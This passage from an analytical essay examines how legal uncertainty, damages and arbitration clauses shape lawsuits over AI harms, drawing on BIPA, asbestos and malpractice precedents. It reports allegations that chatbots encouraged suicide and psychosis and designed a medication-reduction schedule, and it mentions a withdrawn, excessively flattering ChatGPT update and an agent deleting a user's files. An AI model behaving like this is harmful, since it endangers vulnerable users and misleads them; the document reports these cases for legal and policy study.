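- If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
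- If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the link between them.
- If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the earlier example, raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the q that a lawyer needs from 0.5 to 0.33. Better access to evidence can therefore offset a good deal of legal doubt.

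How many claims this brings will also depend on how people pay for them. Many European countries restrict contingency fees, and a losing claimant usually has to pay part of the winner's costs. An injured person there may face the financial risk that an American lawyer would take on, without the lawyer's ability to spread it over many clients. The directive covers medically recognised psychological injury, which matters for chatbot cases. It leaves out people refused a job or a loan, whom the withdrawn proposal might have helped.

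### Doubt can also produce lawsuits

So far doubt has only reduced the number of cases. But it can also increase the number that reach trial, because two sides who disagree about the law will disagree about what a case is worth. George Priest and Benjamin Klein (1984) developed the standard version of this argument in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. In a simple form, the parties go to trial if

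(plaintiff's estimate of winning − defendant's estimate of the same) × D > the costs both would save by settling.

If damages are $900,000 and each side has $60,000 in remaining costs, the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning is more than about 13 percentage points above the defendant's. When the law is clear and both sides put the plaintiff's chance at 40%, they settle. But if the law is uncertain, the plaintiff's lawyer might think there is an 80% chance that the court will recognise the claim, while the defendant thinks 30%. If both still give the plaintiff a 40% chance of winning once the claim is recognised, their overall estimates are 32% and 12%, and the case goes to trial.

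Disagreement among lawyers also helps people find a lawyer, because a client needs only one who is optimistic enough. If each lawyer independently has a 20% chance of accepting, a client who asks five has a 67% chance of finding one who accepts. The actual chance is probably lower, because lawyers' opinions aren't fully independent and a client may well give up after two or three refusals. Still, a lawyer may take the case even when the average q is below the threshold.

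Uncertainty about the law may reduce the number of lawsuits while raising the share that end in a ruling. If so, a few lawsuits could still produce a lot of new law, and each ruling should reduce the uncertainty that kept other cases from being filed.

Companies that expect many similar claims have a reason to prevent this. Suppose that losing the case above would cost the defendant another $5 million in later claims. Without those later claims, the defendant would pay at most 0.12 × $900,000 + $60,000 = $168,000 to settle. The plaintiff would want at least 0.32 × $900,000 − $60,000 = $228,000, so they would not settle. With the later claims, the defendant would pay up to 0.12 × $5.9 million + $60,000 = $768,000. The plaintiff would probably accept, and the next plaintiff's lawyer would still have to guess q.

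## Does clearer law bring more cases?

If doubt about the law keeps cases out of court, more people should sue once a court settles the question in plaintiffs' favour. Several changes in American law allow a rough test, because we know when they happened and roughly how many suits were filed before and after. But the money at stake, the publicity or the technology usually changed at about the same time, so the effect of the law is hard to isolate.

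### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The closest parallel for AI is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand or eye. A company must tell people in writing that it is collecting such data and why, and get their written consent. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose, plus lawyers' fees. A winning plaintiff gets these fixed sums, called *statutory damages*, without proving any loss.

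Many violations resemble the AI harms that people rarely pursue. For example, an employer installs a fingerprint clock and its workers use it every day, but few lose money or know that the law requires their consent.

For seven years nobody brought a class action, a suit on behalf of many people. Maatman, Ahlering and Karasik, lawyers who defend companies, counted 15 class actions in Illinois by the end of 2016, the first in 2015. The later figures below come from the law firm Duane Morris, as reported by Maatman and Riley in *DMCAR Trend #4* and by Legal Newsline.

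| Year | BIPA suits | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2016 | 15 in total | Legislature passes the act (2008) |
| 2017 | 57 | Appeals court requires more than a technical violation (December) |
| 2019 | 321 | State Supreme Court drops that requirement (January) |
| 2022 | 362 | None |
| 2023 | 417 | State Supreme Court allows five years to sue, and a claim for every scan (February) |
| 2024 | 427 | Legislature limits plaintiffs to one award per person (August) |
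| 2025 | 150 | None |

Until 2019, it was unsettled who counted as "aggrieved". Stacy Rosenbach had sued the amusement park company Six Flags for scanning her 14-year-old son's fingerprint for a season pass without proper consent. Six Flags replied that he had suffered no actual harm. The appeals court largely agreed with the company in December 2017, but the Illinois Supreme Court sided with Rosenbach on 25 January 2019.

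Statutory damages did not change during this period, so it isolates the effect of the legal question fairly well. K&L Gates' *BIPA Trending* (2018) reports that new suits became rare in the first half of 2018, probably because of the appeals court's ruling. On 30 May the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and plaintiffs filed eight suits in the first week of June.

Lawyers seem to have responded to their chance of winning, the q in the earlier calculation, rather than to clarity itself. Filings fell after the appeals court made the law clearer, then rose after the Supreme Court reopened the question and made the law less certain.

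The rise from 57 suits in 2017 to 321 in 2019 probably overstates the effect of the *Rosenbach* ruling. Maatman and colleagues counted about 161 suits in 2019 up to late June, including 151 in the 148 days after the decision. That leaves about ten for the 24 days before it. The pace rose from roughly 0.4 suits a day to 1.0, a factor of about 2.5. With only ten suits in the earlier period, the true factor could be from about 1.3 to 5. Some lawyers may also have held cases back until the court ruled, which would exaggerate the jump.

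Filings had started to grow before any higher court ruled, from 15 in 2015 and 2016 combined to 57 in 2017. Legal Dive, citing the analysis by Maatman and colleagues, dates the increase to when a plaintiffs' law firm began bringing these cases. Three firms later filed more than half of all the class actions.

Biometric technology was also spreading. In *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) reviewed 909 federal cases and found that the types of scan and industry involved largely matched how businesses had adopted the technology. They still consider *Rosenbach* the most consequential of the decisions behind the increase from 12 federal cases in 2018 to 173 in 2020. Bloomberg Law counted only about 90 for 2020, according to Biometric Update's *BIPA filings in federal court down*, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

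### Separating clear law from large damages

Statutory damages did not bring lawsuits by themselves, since the same amounts were available from 2008. But later changes show that the damages matter a great deal.

In February 2023, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the law again each time it scans someone without consent. For an employer with 100 workers who each scan a finger twice a day for 250 days, damages of $1,000 per worker would total $100,000. At $1,000 per scan, they would total $50 million for one year, though a judge could award less.

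Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Cases Jump 65% After Seminal Ruling* (2023) counted 122 new suits in state courts in the two months after *Cothron*, compared with 74 in the two months before. One lawyer it interviewed attributed the increase to both the clearer law and the higher damages. But one Chicago firm had brought at least 72 of the cases since the decision. Excluding that firm's cases leaves about 50, fewer than before the ruling, although the firm may also have filed some of the earlier 74. Over the whole year, filings rose only 15%.

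The 2024 amendment is a cleaner test because it cut the damages without making it less clear who could sue. The employer with 100 workers now faces $100,000 for careless violations, and a lawyer taking a third would earn about $33,000, too little to pay for most class actions. With 1,000 workers, the fee would be about $333,000. Filings fell by 65% in 2025. Maatman told Legal Newsline that the remaining suits tend to target organisations with classes of more than 1,000 people, which fits these fee estimates.

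Another defence lawyer, John Ochoa, told Legal Newsline that the suits were slowing mainly because lawyers were "running out of people to sue". Federal filings had started to fall before the amendment, from more than two dozen in the first quarter of 2023 to 13 in the first quarter of 2024. But total filings rose slightly in 2024, so the amendment is probably the main reason for the sudden drop in 2025. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court applied the new limit retroactively, so lawyers with older cases now have less to gain too.

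Illinois also has a genetic privacy law, passed in 1998, that lets "aggrieved" people sue for steep statutory damages. Carlson, Fogel and Brown (2024), in *A New Wave of Class Actions*, describe it as largely dormant for 25 years until plaintiffs filed more than 50 suits in 2023. National Law Review counted two suits against employers in 2021, none in 2022 and more than 20 in 2023. *Rosenbach* had clarified the meaning of "aggrieved" four years before the surge. A likely reason for the delay is that lawyers first had to learn from the biometric cases how profitable such suits could be.

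Where people have no right to sue, even a clear rule brings few cases. Texas passed its own biometric law in 2009 but let only the state attorney general enforce it. The first lawsuit came in 2022, against Meta, which agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion.

Large damages can also attract suits when the law is unclear. California's 1967 wiretapping law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, and plaintiffs now use it against websites that track their visitors. Courts disagree about whether it applies. In autumn 2025 one federal judge in California let such a case against Adidas proceed, while another had rejected a similar one against Converse. Maatman and Riley report that plaintiffs have filed hundreds if not thousands of cases over such website technologies, and they think the disagreement among courts is contributing to the number of suits.

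Plaintiffs brought similar claims under a federal law on video rental records, with damages of up to $2,500. They filed 137 class actions in 2023 and 116 in 2024. In May 2025 an appeals court read that law narrowly. Maatman and Riley believe such rulings reduced filings that year by making the law clearer in the defendants' favour.

### Asbestos

Asbestos litigation shows how long the effect of a favourable ruling can take to appear. Clarence Borel, who had installed asbestos insulation for more than 30 years, sued its manufacturers in 1969, when courts were starting to apply strict liability to defective products. In September 1973, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a federal appeals court applied strict liability to insulation sold without adequate warnings and upheld a verdict for Borel's widow.

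Few people had sued asbestos manufacturers before. The largest manufacturer, Johns-Manville, faced about 16,500 suits when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) estimates that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002.

*Borel* clearly mattered, because it gave sick workers someone other than their employers to sue. They usually could not sue their employers and were covered instead by workers' compensation, a no-fault scheme. *Courts as Policymakers* explains that this scheme suited accidents better than diseases. Its deadlines were short, and a disease that appeared decades after exposure was hard to link to a particular workplace.

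But several other things changed in the 1970s. Many workers had breathed asbestos in wartime shipyards, and the resulting cancers often take 20 to 40 years to appear, so more people were falling ill. Medical research in the 1960s had made the link between asbestos and cancer much better known. In 1977, lawyers obtained company documents suggesting that manufacturers had known about the danger for decades, which made cases easier to win and potentially worth more.

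Filings rose most sharply in the 1990s, about 20 years after *Borel*. According to Carroll and colleagues, people without cancer filed about 90% of new claims, and many of them could still carry out their daily activities normally. Lawyers had learned to settle claims in bulk for flat fees, and courts sometimes tried as many as 100 cases together. These methods lowered the cost of each case enough to make small claims worth bringing. A similar change could matter for AI harms, since many of them involve small losses.

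### Sexual harassment at work

American law has banned sex discrimination at work since 1964, but UMass Amherst notes that the legal status of sexual harassment was unclear until 1986. That June, the Supreme Court ruled in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* that a hostile working environment could be illegal even if the victim lost no pay. The steepest known rise in complaints came five years after the ruling.

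On 11 October 1991, Anita Hill testified before the Senate that Clarence Thomas, a Supreme Court nominee, had harassed her. Thomas denied it. On 21 November, the president signed a new Civil Rights Act, which gave victims the right to a jury trial and up to $300,000 in damages to compensate for emotional harm and punish employers. Before that, a worker who won a federal harassment case could usually recover only lost pay.

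People filed between about 6,000 and 7,000 harassment charges in fiscal 1991, depending on the count. Radford University's copy of the official figures shows 10,532 in fiscal 1992, which began ten days before Hill testified, and 15,342 in 1996. Charges therefore rose by at least half in fiscal 1992. The publicity and the new damages came six weeks apart that year, so annual figures cannot separate their effects.

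Sex discrimination charges of all kinds rose by only 9% between 1992 and 1996, according to the EEOC, while harassment charges rose by 46%. The new damages were available for other kinds of sex discrimination too, so the difference suggests that the publicity had its own effect. This is only a partial check, because many harassment victims had lost no pay and so the damages helped them most. The harassment figures also include charges filed with state agencies, so only the growth rates are comparable.

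Even after all three changes, few victims complained formally. The Feminist Majority Foundation's *Sexual Harassment Claims Increases Dramatically* cites a 1995 report on federal workplaces in which 6% of victims had filed an official complaint. Many kept silent because they feared retaliation and losing their jobs.

### A cap on malpractice damages

The Texas legislature did the reverse by making established claims less valuable. For malpractice suits filed from September 2003, it capped damages for pain and other non-financial harm at $250,000 against doctors, with separate caps for hospitals. Lawyers rushed to file before the deadline. Malpractice claims then fell by more than half over the following years, although it was still clear that patients could sue for negligence.

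We would expect this from the lawyer's calculation. A retired patient has no lost wages, so most of her damages may be subject to the cap. If she has an even chance of winning, a one-third fee on $250,000 is worth about $42,000 on average, roughly half of what the malpractice lawyers in Shepherd's survey seemed to need to break even. In Stephen Daniels and Joanne Martin's surveys of Texas plaintiffs' lawyers, many reported taking fewer malpractice cases after the change.

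The cap was probably not the only cause. Texas also tightened the rules on expert reports and made emergency-room cases harder to win. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman (2013), in *The Receding Tide of Medical Malpractice Litigation*, found that paid claims per doctor were falling across the country, including in states without caps, but fell faster in states that had just adopted one.

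### Chatbot suits from 2024 to 2026

The number of AI suits has grown even though the law has stayed uncertain. Megan Garcia filed the first suit over a suicide linked to a chatbot in October 2024, against Character.AI and Google. In some well-known cases, families have gone to court quickly.

| Person who died | Company sued | Death | Lawsuit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Character.AI, Google | February 2024 | October 2024 | 8 months |
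| Adam Raine, 16 | OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character.AI, Google | November 2023 | September 2025 | 22 months |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | OpenAI | July 2025 | November 2025 | 3 months |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | Google | October 2025 | March 2026 | 5 months |

The median is five months, compared with seven years between BIPA's passage and its first class action. The families usually had the chat records, so they could connect the death to a product within weeks. More recently, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit over a woman's death earlier in 2026. Her parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine.

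The usual delay is probably longer than these. Families who take two years to recognise the connection and find a lawyer have not yet sued over a death in 2025, so they are missing from the table. People whose relatives deleted their accounts, or who never looked at those accounts, may not sue at all.

The most careful count, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025), listed six product liability suits on 2 November 2025, five against Character.AI and Google and one against OpenAI. Four days later, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* called this the first coordinated campaign of its kind. Stan reported that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI alone by 8 June 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two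 by adults who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis.

The number of these suits against OpenAI grew from one to eight in a week and to more than 20 in seven months. Sources differ on the total against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025. The psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026) counted "at least 10", while the tracker and the November filings add up to 13. In seven of the ten cases Frances and Pierre describe, the user had died by suicide. Lawyers are therefore bringing cases with very large damages, and few over lesser injuries from chatbots.

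### The *Garcia* ruling or the press coverage?

If doubt about the law had been keeping other families from suing, their lawsuits should have started soon after Judge Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025.

Plaintiffs brought two of the tracker's six suits, Garcia's and one by two Texas families, in the seven months before the ruling and none in the three months after it. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, three more suits against Character.AI followed in mid-September, and the seven against OpenAI came in November.

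Many of the injuries behind the apparent rise in lawsuits after Conway's ruling were new. Raine died weeks before the ruling and Shamblin two months after it, so neither family could have sued much earlier. The best evidence that the ruling encouraged lawsuits is a case like Juliana Peralta's. She died in November 2023, and her parents sued four months after the ruling, shortly before a two-year deadline might have expired. The deadline could explain that timing just as well as the ruling could.

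Press coverage is another plausible explanation for the rise in filings. The *New York Times* reported the Raine case on the day his parents sued, and the largest group of filings so far came ten weeks later. However, newspapers also covered Garcia's suit widely in October 2024, and only one more case appeared on the tracker that year.

ChatGPT's weekly users also doubled in 2025, from about 400 million in February to 800 million in October, so injuries would have doubled even if the rate of harm per user had stayed the same. In April, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made the chatbot excessively flattering, which may have raised that rate.

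A small group of lawyers also decides when many of these suits are filed. According to the Center for Humane Technology, Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center represented the plaintiffs in all seven November cases. The two groups had also worked on Garcia's case. The seven suits were filed on the same day, which reflects the lawyers' planning more than separate decisions by the families.

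Other firms have since started looking for clients. Lieff Cabraser's *AI Chatbot Dangers* offers a free case evaluation to people harmed by chatbots, and Morgan & Morgan's *AI Chatbot Lawsuits* explains the existing cases to families. Pages like these also help people recognise an injury. They appeared while the law was still unsettled. In March 2026, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* described it as unclear whether courts would extend strict product liability to language models.

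The *Garcia* ruling may have had no effect on the number of lawsuits or may have increased it modestly, but there are too few cases and too many simultaneous changes to tell. It is hard to argue that the ruling was decisive, because the first plaintiffs sued without it and most of the later ones were injured around or after the decision.

### Copyright owners sued while the law was unsettled

Copyright disputes over AI began earlier than disputes over chatbot injuries and produced many more suits, even though the central legal question was just as unsettled. AI developers train their models on books, pictures, music and news articles, often without permission. They argue that this is *fair use*, an exception that lets people use copyrighted work for certain purposes. No American court ruled on whether fair use covers training generative AI until June 2025.

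Copyright owners sued AI companies without waiting for clearer law. Programmers sued over a code-writing assistant in November 2022, artists and the photo agency Getty Images sued makers of image generators early in 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. By October 2025, the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed about 50 copyright suits against AI companies, compared with six product liability suits on its other list.

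These plaintiffs had advantages over an injured person. Many were companies or members of trade bodies that already had lawyers on staff. They could also find evidence without the defendant's help, for example by searching published training datasets for their own titles or by prompting a model until it reproduced an article.

They also stood to win a lot of money. American law sets statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. A class that won a case covering 500,000 books would be entitled to at least $375 million. Even with a 10% chance of winning and a fee of one fifth, a lawyer could expect to earn $7.5 million on average. After a judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its keeping of pirated copies was not, the company agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers about $1.5 billion, or roughly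 $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works.

The likelihood of a lawsuit also varies within copyright law. An artist who had not registered a picture before the infringement generally cannot get statutory damages or lawyers' fees, so a suit is rarely worthwhile. A large publisher is much more likely to sue, even though the fair-use question is equally uncertain for both.

Copyright plaintiffs start from an established cause of action, because copying a protected book without permission is infringement unless an exception applies. A family suing over a chatbot has to establish that the company owed a duty at all. Some of the gap between 50 suits and six may therefore reflect a lower q in the chatbot cases.

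The law firm Edelson, however, brings both copyright cases and suits over chatbot deaths (Edelson, 2026). It also represented Facebook users in a BIPA case that settled for $650 million. Lieff Cabraser represented authors in the Anthropic case. Experienced firms like these can finance a case on a doubtful legal theory if the potential damages are large enough.

### How much doubt about the law can explain

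These episodes give a rough idea of how much each factor matters. The *Rosenbach* ruling multiplied filings by about 2.5, or by 5.6 if it caused the whole rise from 2017 to 2019. The cut in BIPA damages reduced them by a factor of nearly three. Recognition may matter far more, since people who blamed someone for an extremely serious injury in RAND's newer survey were about 24 times as likely to seek compensation as the seriously disabled patients in the Utah and Colorado hospitals. Because these figures come from different populations, they are more useful for ranking the factors than for comparing their exact sizes.

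The answer also depends on whether one compares actual claims with the number expected under settled law or with the number of injuries. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people injured by AI systems would claim under settled law, about the rate in the hospital studies, and that doubt about the law reduces this to 4. Doubt then removes 80% of the claims that courts and insurers would otherwise see, and someone who reads only court dockets will notice this drop. But 980 of the 996 people who do not claim would not have claimed anyway, so doubt accounts for less than 2% of the unclaimed injuries.

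The share of missing cases explained by legal doubt should vary between types of harm. Doubt seems to explain little for deaths linked to chatbots, because families have records, large claims and organised lawyers, and they sued before the law was clear. For rejected job applicants, most of the missing cases probably result from people not knowing that software was involved and from losses too small to pay for a lawyer. A favourable ruling would remove neither obstacle, although a class action can reduce the problem of small losses.

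Doubt about the law probably matters most for serious injuries short of death, such as a hospital stay after bad medical advice from a chatbot. The damages may be enough to pay for a case under settled law but too small to justify a test case. The next appeals court ruling in favour of a chatbot plaintiff will be a better test of this effect than *Garcia* was, provided that researchers count only suits over injuries that happened before the ruling. If doubt was holding the injured people back, they would probably sue in the months after the ruling.

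## Claims that end in private

Most claims never reach court, and many end in an agreement without any dispute. A claim against an AI company can end at the company's support desk, in arbitration or in a confidential settlement. Even when a case goes to court, its main evidence can remain sealed. The injured person may get a fair result in any of these cases, but regulators, researchers and other victims learn little or nothing from it.

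### The support desk

Someone who complains that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, or that an agent deleted her files, usually starts with the company's help page. The company may refund her, change the model or do nothing, and often it has the only record of what it did.

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, a user must first notify the company of the dispute and allow 60 days for talks for most claims. Either side can ask for a settlement conference, and legal deadlines pause in the meantime. On the notice form, OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions*, users state which product the complaint concerns and which category describes it. These answers could let OpenAI, but not outsiders, count complaints by product and type.

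Resolving a dispute in private is probably the best way to handle a wrong charge on a credit card. The public loses more when the complaint concerns a fault that affects other users, because each user sees only her own case.

### Arbitration in the terms of service

In *arbitration*, a private decision-maker, often a retired judge or a lawyer, hears the dispute instead of a court, and the decision is normally final. *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (Estlund, 2018) describes how little of this process the public sees. Unlike a lawsuit, an arbitration claim does not start with a complaint on a public docket. Any hearing usually takes place in a private conference room, and arbitrators write brief decisions that they rarely publish.

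AI companies' terms for handling disputes differ a good deal. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) send disputes to courts in San Francisco and do not ban class actions. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the chatbot Grok, send them to courts in two Texas counties. The entries below for Character.AI and Google's general terms come from summaries by Terms.Law and ConductAtlas, so they are less certain than the other three.

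| Company | Date or source of terms | Where disputes go | Class actions | Opting out of arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 January 2026 | Arbitration, or small claims court | Banned | Within 30 days, by online form |
| Character.AI | Terms.Law | Arbitration, or small claims court | Banned | Within 30 days, by email |
| SpaceXSI | 27 October 2026 | Texas courts, with arbitration if that clause fails | Banned | Arbitration is only a fallback |
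| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | San Francisco courts | Not banned | Not needed |
| Google | ConductAtlas | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Not banned | Not needed |

The terms that apply depend on the product as well as the company. Google has separate arbitration terms for its devices. People who use Grok inside the social network X are bound by X's own terms. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that the 2026 version of those terms allows one year to file federal claims and two to file state claims.

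Probably few people use the opt-outs, because users seldom read the terms and a 30-day window is likely to close before they are harmed. OpenAI and Anthropic also limit their liability to the greater of $100 or the user's recent payments, as far as the law permits. American courts often refuse to apply such caps to personal injuries, but a user who reads one may not know that.

Arbitration clauses bind only people who agreed to them. A woman depicted in a sexual deepfake may never have used the software that made it. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that a class action over such images made with Grok was filed directly in federal court in January 2026. American law usually lets minors cancel their contracts, and courts disagree about whether a dead user's agreement binds the relatives who sue. Companies may still try to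 enforce the clauses in such cases. A Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had pushed her family's case into arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15. She also said the company had argued that it owed at most $100, but the company denied making that argument.

Even an adult user may not have legally agreed to a service's terms. A class action filed in May 2026 alleges that OpenAI let third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, points out that the notice about the terms sits at the bottom of ChatGPT's homepage, where a user can send a message without seeing it. If a court finds the notice sufficient, the plaintiff will probably have to pursue the claim alone in confidential arbitration. Otherwise, the case could proceed on behalf of millions of people.

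### Do arbitration clauses reduce the number of claims?

Estlund argues, using American employment disputes from 2016, that arbitration clauses make most claims disappear rather than just moving them somewhere less visible. About 60 million employees, 56% of non-union workers in the private sector, had to arbitrate, and the rest could sue.

Estlund first estimated how many employment claims reached the courts:

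- 26,300 federal lawsuits, after removing a share for government employees
- 195,000 lawsuits in state courts
- 350,000 people covered by federal group lawsuits over pay, assuming 7,000 such suits with 50 people each

That makes about 571,000. If workers with arbitration clauses had claimed as often as other workers, they would have filed between 320,000 and 727,000 arbitration claims. The lower figure assumes that they also filed in court at the normal rate, and the higher figure assumes that none of them did. Estlund puts the actual number of arbitration claims at 5,126, which is less than 2% of the expected number and leaves 315,000 to 722,000 claims missing.

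The figure of 5,126 seems to be a small slip. It is twice the average yearly filings with the American Arbitration Association from 2012 to 2016, because about half of the clauses name that organisation. Twice the 2016 number alone would be 5,758, which is still under 2%.

The assumption of 50 people per group lawsuit matters more, since it accounts for three-fifths of the total. Without it, the expected number falls to between 124,000 and 282,000, and workers filed roughly 2% to 4% of that. Even in Estlund's narrowest comparison, which leaves out state courts and group lawsuits, 65% to 85% of the expected claims are missing.

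Some of the missing claims may not be lost. Estlund notes that employers with arbitration clauses may treat workers better or worse than other employers do, and that some of them settle complaints through mediation before anyone files a claim. Neither factor seems large enough to explain a gap of this size. *Where Have All the Claims Gone?* (Malin, 2018) quibbles with parts of Estlund's article but finds its case compelling.

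Claims may disappear in arbitration because lawyers can expect to earn much less there than in court. In the figures Estlund collects, employees won something in 19.1% of AAA arbitrations, with a median award of $36,500. They won 29.7% of federal discrimination cases, with a median award of $176,426. If the median is a typical award, a one-third fee averages about $2,300 per arbitration and $17,500 per court case, counting losses. These are not the lawyer's only possible earnings, since employment laws often make a losing employer pay the worker's lawyer.

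Estlund focuses on employees but thinks the effect on consumers has probably been proportionally greater, mainly because of bans on class actions. Such bans would affect users who each lose a few dollars to the same chatbot fault.

### The case for arbitration

Defenders of arbitration compare it with what most people get from the courts, which is often nothing. According to surveys Estlund cites, employment lawyers accept about 10% of the people who ask them for help. Supporters such as the law professor Samuel Estreicher have argued that low-paid workers are more likely to get a hearing in arbitration because it is faster and cheaper. Alexander Colvin, whose data Estlund uses, found that employees waited about a year for an arbitration hearing, roughly half the usual wait for a federal trial.

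Employees can also win without a lawyer. About a quarter of those in Colvin's data represented themselves, and they won 18.3% of the time, compared with 22.9% for those with lawyers. Their average award was less than half as large, but they may have had smaller claims. Estreicher and colleagues also dispute comparisons of win rates in court and arbitration, because courts dismiss many weak cases early and most settlements are invisible in both.

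Arbitration clauses don't always suppress claims. Since Estlund wrote, lawyers have found a way to bring many small claims at once, known as *mass arbitration*. The company usually pays most of the fees in a consumer or employment arbitration, so thousands of simultaneous claims can cost it millions of dollars before any are decided. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, with fees of about $9.5 million. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 demands, many over its Alexa devices.

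Companies have since rewritten their terms. When 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, OpenAI's terms group them into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees per batch. Five thousand claims would produce 100 sets of fees instead of 5,000. Google planned a similar rule for advertisers from July 2026, with batches of up to 100, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Google Seeks to Change the Rules as Advertisers File Arbitration Demands*. Batches will probably make the process more efficient, as Google told advertisers, but they also remove much of the pressure that made mass arbitration work.

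### The Character.AI settlement

The first prominent lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide, brought by Megan Garcia, ended in a private agreement. A filing on 7 January 2026 showed that she had settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

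*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the court filings gave no details of the terms and contained no admission of liability. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers said in a joint statement that they would keep working together on the safety of young people. The company had announced in October 2025, before the settlement, that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. Outsiders cannot tell whether the settlement obliges the company to keep that ban.

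The agreement also left the main legal questions open. No appeals court will review Judge Conway's early rulings on whether the app is a product and whether its output is speech, and no jury will decide whether the conversations caused Sewell Setzer's death or whether Google was responsible. The plaintiffs argued that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google, which later rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal.

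Both sides had good reasons to settle. A family avoids years of litigation over a child's most private messages, and the company avoids a ruling that could help later plaintiffs.

In Garcia's case every defendant settled together, so no claims were left to try. The first trial over social media addiction went ahead because only some of the defendants settled. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) reports that Snap and TikTok settled with the plaintiff in January 2026, TikTok only hours before jury selection, while her claims against Meta and YouTube remained. By June, according to Stan, social media suits had produced $375 million in verdicts.

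### Sealed evidence

During *discovery*, the stage before an American trial, each side must give the other relevant documents. Courts once kept this material on file for anyone to read. Since rule changes in the 1980s and 1990s, lawyers have exchanged it privately, usually under a *protective order* that keeps it confidential. A document normally becomes public only if someone uses it at trial or attaches it to a court filing, and a judge can *seal* the filing to keep it from the public.

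Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) examined the 115 largest groups of defective-product cases that federal courts had consolidated over 20 years, covering nearly 250,000 lawsuits over deaths and injuries. Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of the groups. In 85% of those, the judge gave no reason, although the law usually requires one. Reuters' *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators* counted 55 groups with sealed safety information, only three of which had protective orders that specifically allowed some sharing.

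The investigation's main example is OxyContin, an opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma. West Virginia sued the company in 2001 for playing down the drug's risks. In 2004 a judge ruled that the state's evidence, which he had sealed, was strong enough for a trial. Purdue settled for $10 million almost immediately. The sealed documents became public only in 2016, when the *Los Angeles Times* obtained copies. They showed that the drug often wore off before the 12 hours Purdue advertised, which exposed patients to withdrawal.

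About 245,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in those 12 years. Many would have died anyway, and nobody knows how many lives earlier disclosure would have saved. The link between disclosure and action is clearer for the Remington 700 rifle, which could fire without warning. From the early 1980s, judges kept evidence about its trigger sealed. In 2014 one judge refused, and the company then recalled the rifles. By then, nearly 200 people had died in shootings blamed on the fault.

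Plaintiffs' lawyers often agree to secrecy because it gets them the documents sooner and their duty is to their own client. Grouping similar cases extends the secrecy, since one order can cover all of them. For example, the San Francisco judge handling the twelve coordinated ChatGPT cases could seal an internal document for every family at once.

Some secrecy is justified. Levine (2019), a Reuters journalist who testified to Congress about the investigation, accepted that courts should protect medical records and real trade secrets but said judges seldom weigh the need for secrecy against the public interest. Al Cortese, a former lobbyist for secrecy, told Reuters that companies' files remain private information even in a public court case. This argument has some force in AI cases, because the evidence may include details of how a model works and other users' conversations. But a judge can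 black out names and technical details without hiding a test in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

### Laws that limit secrecy

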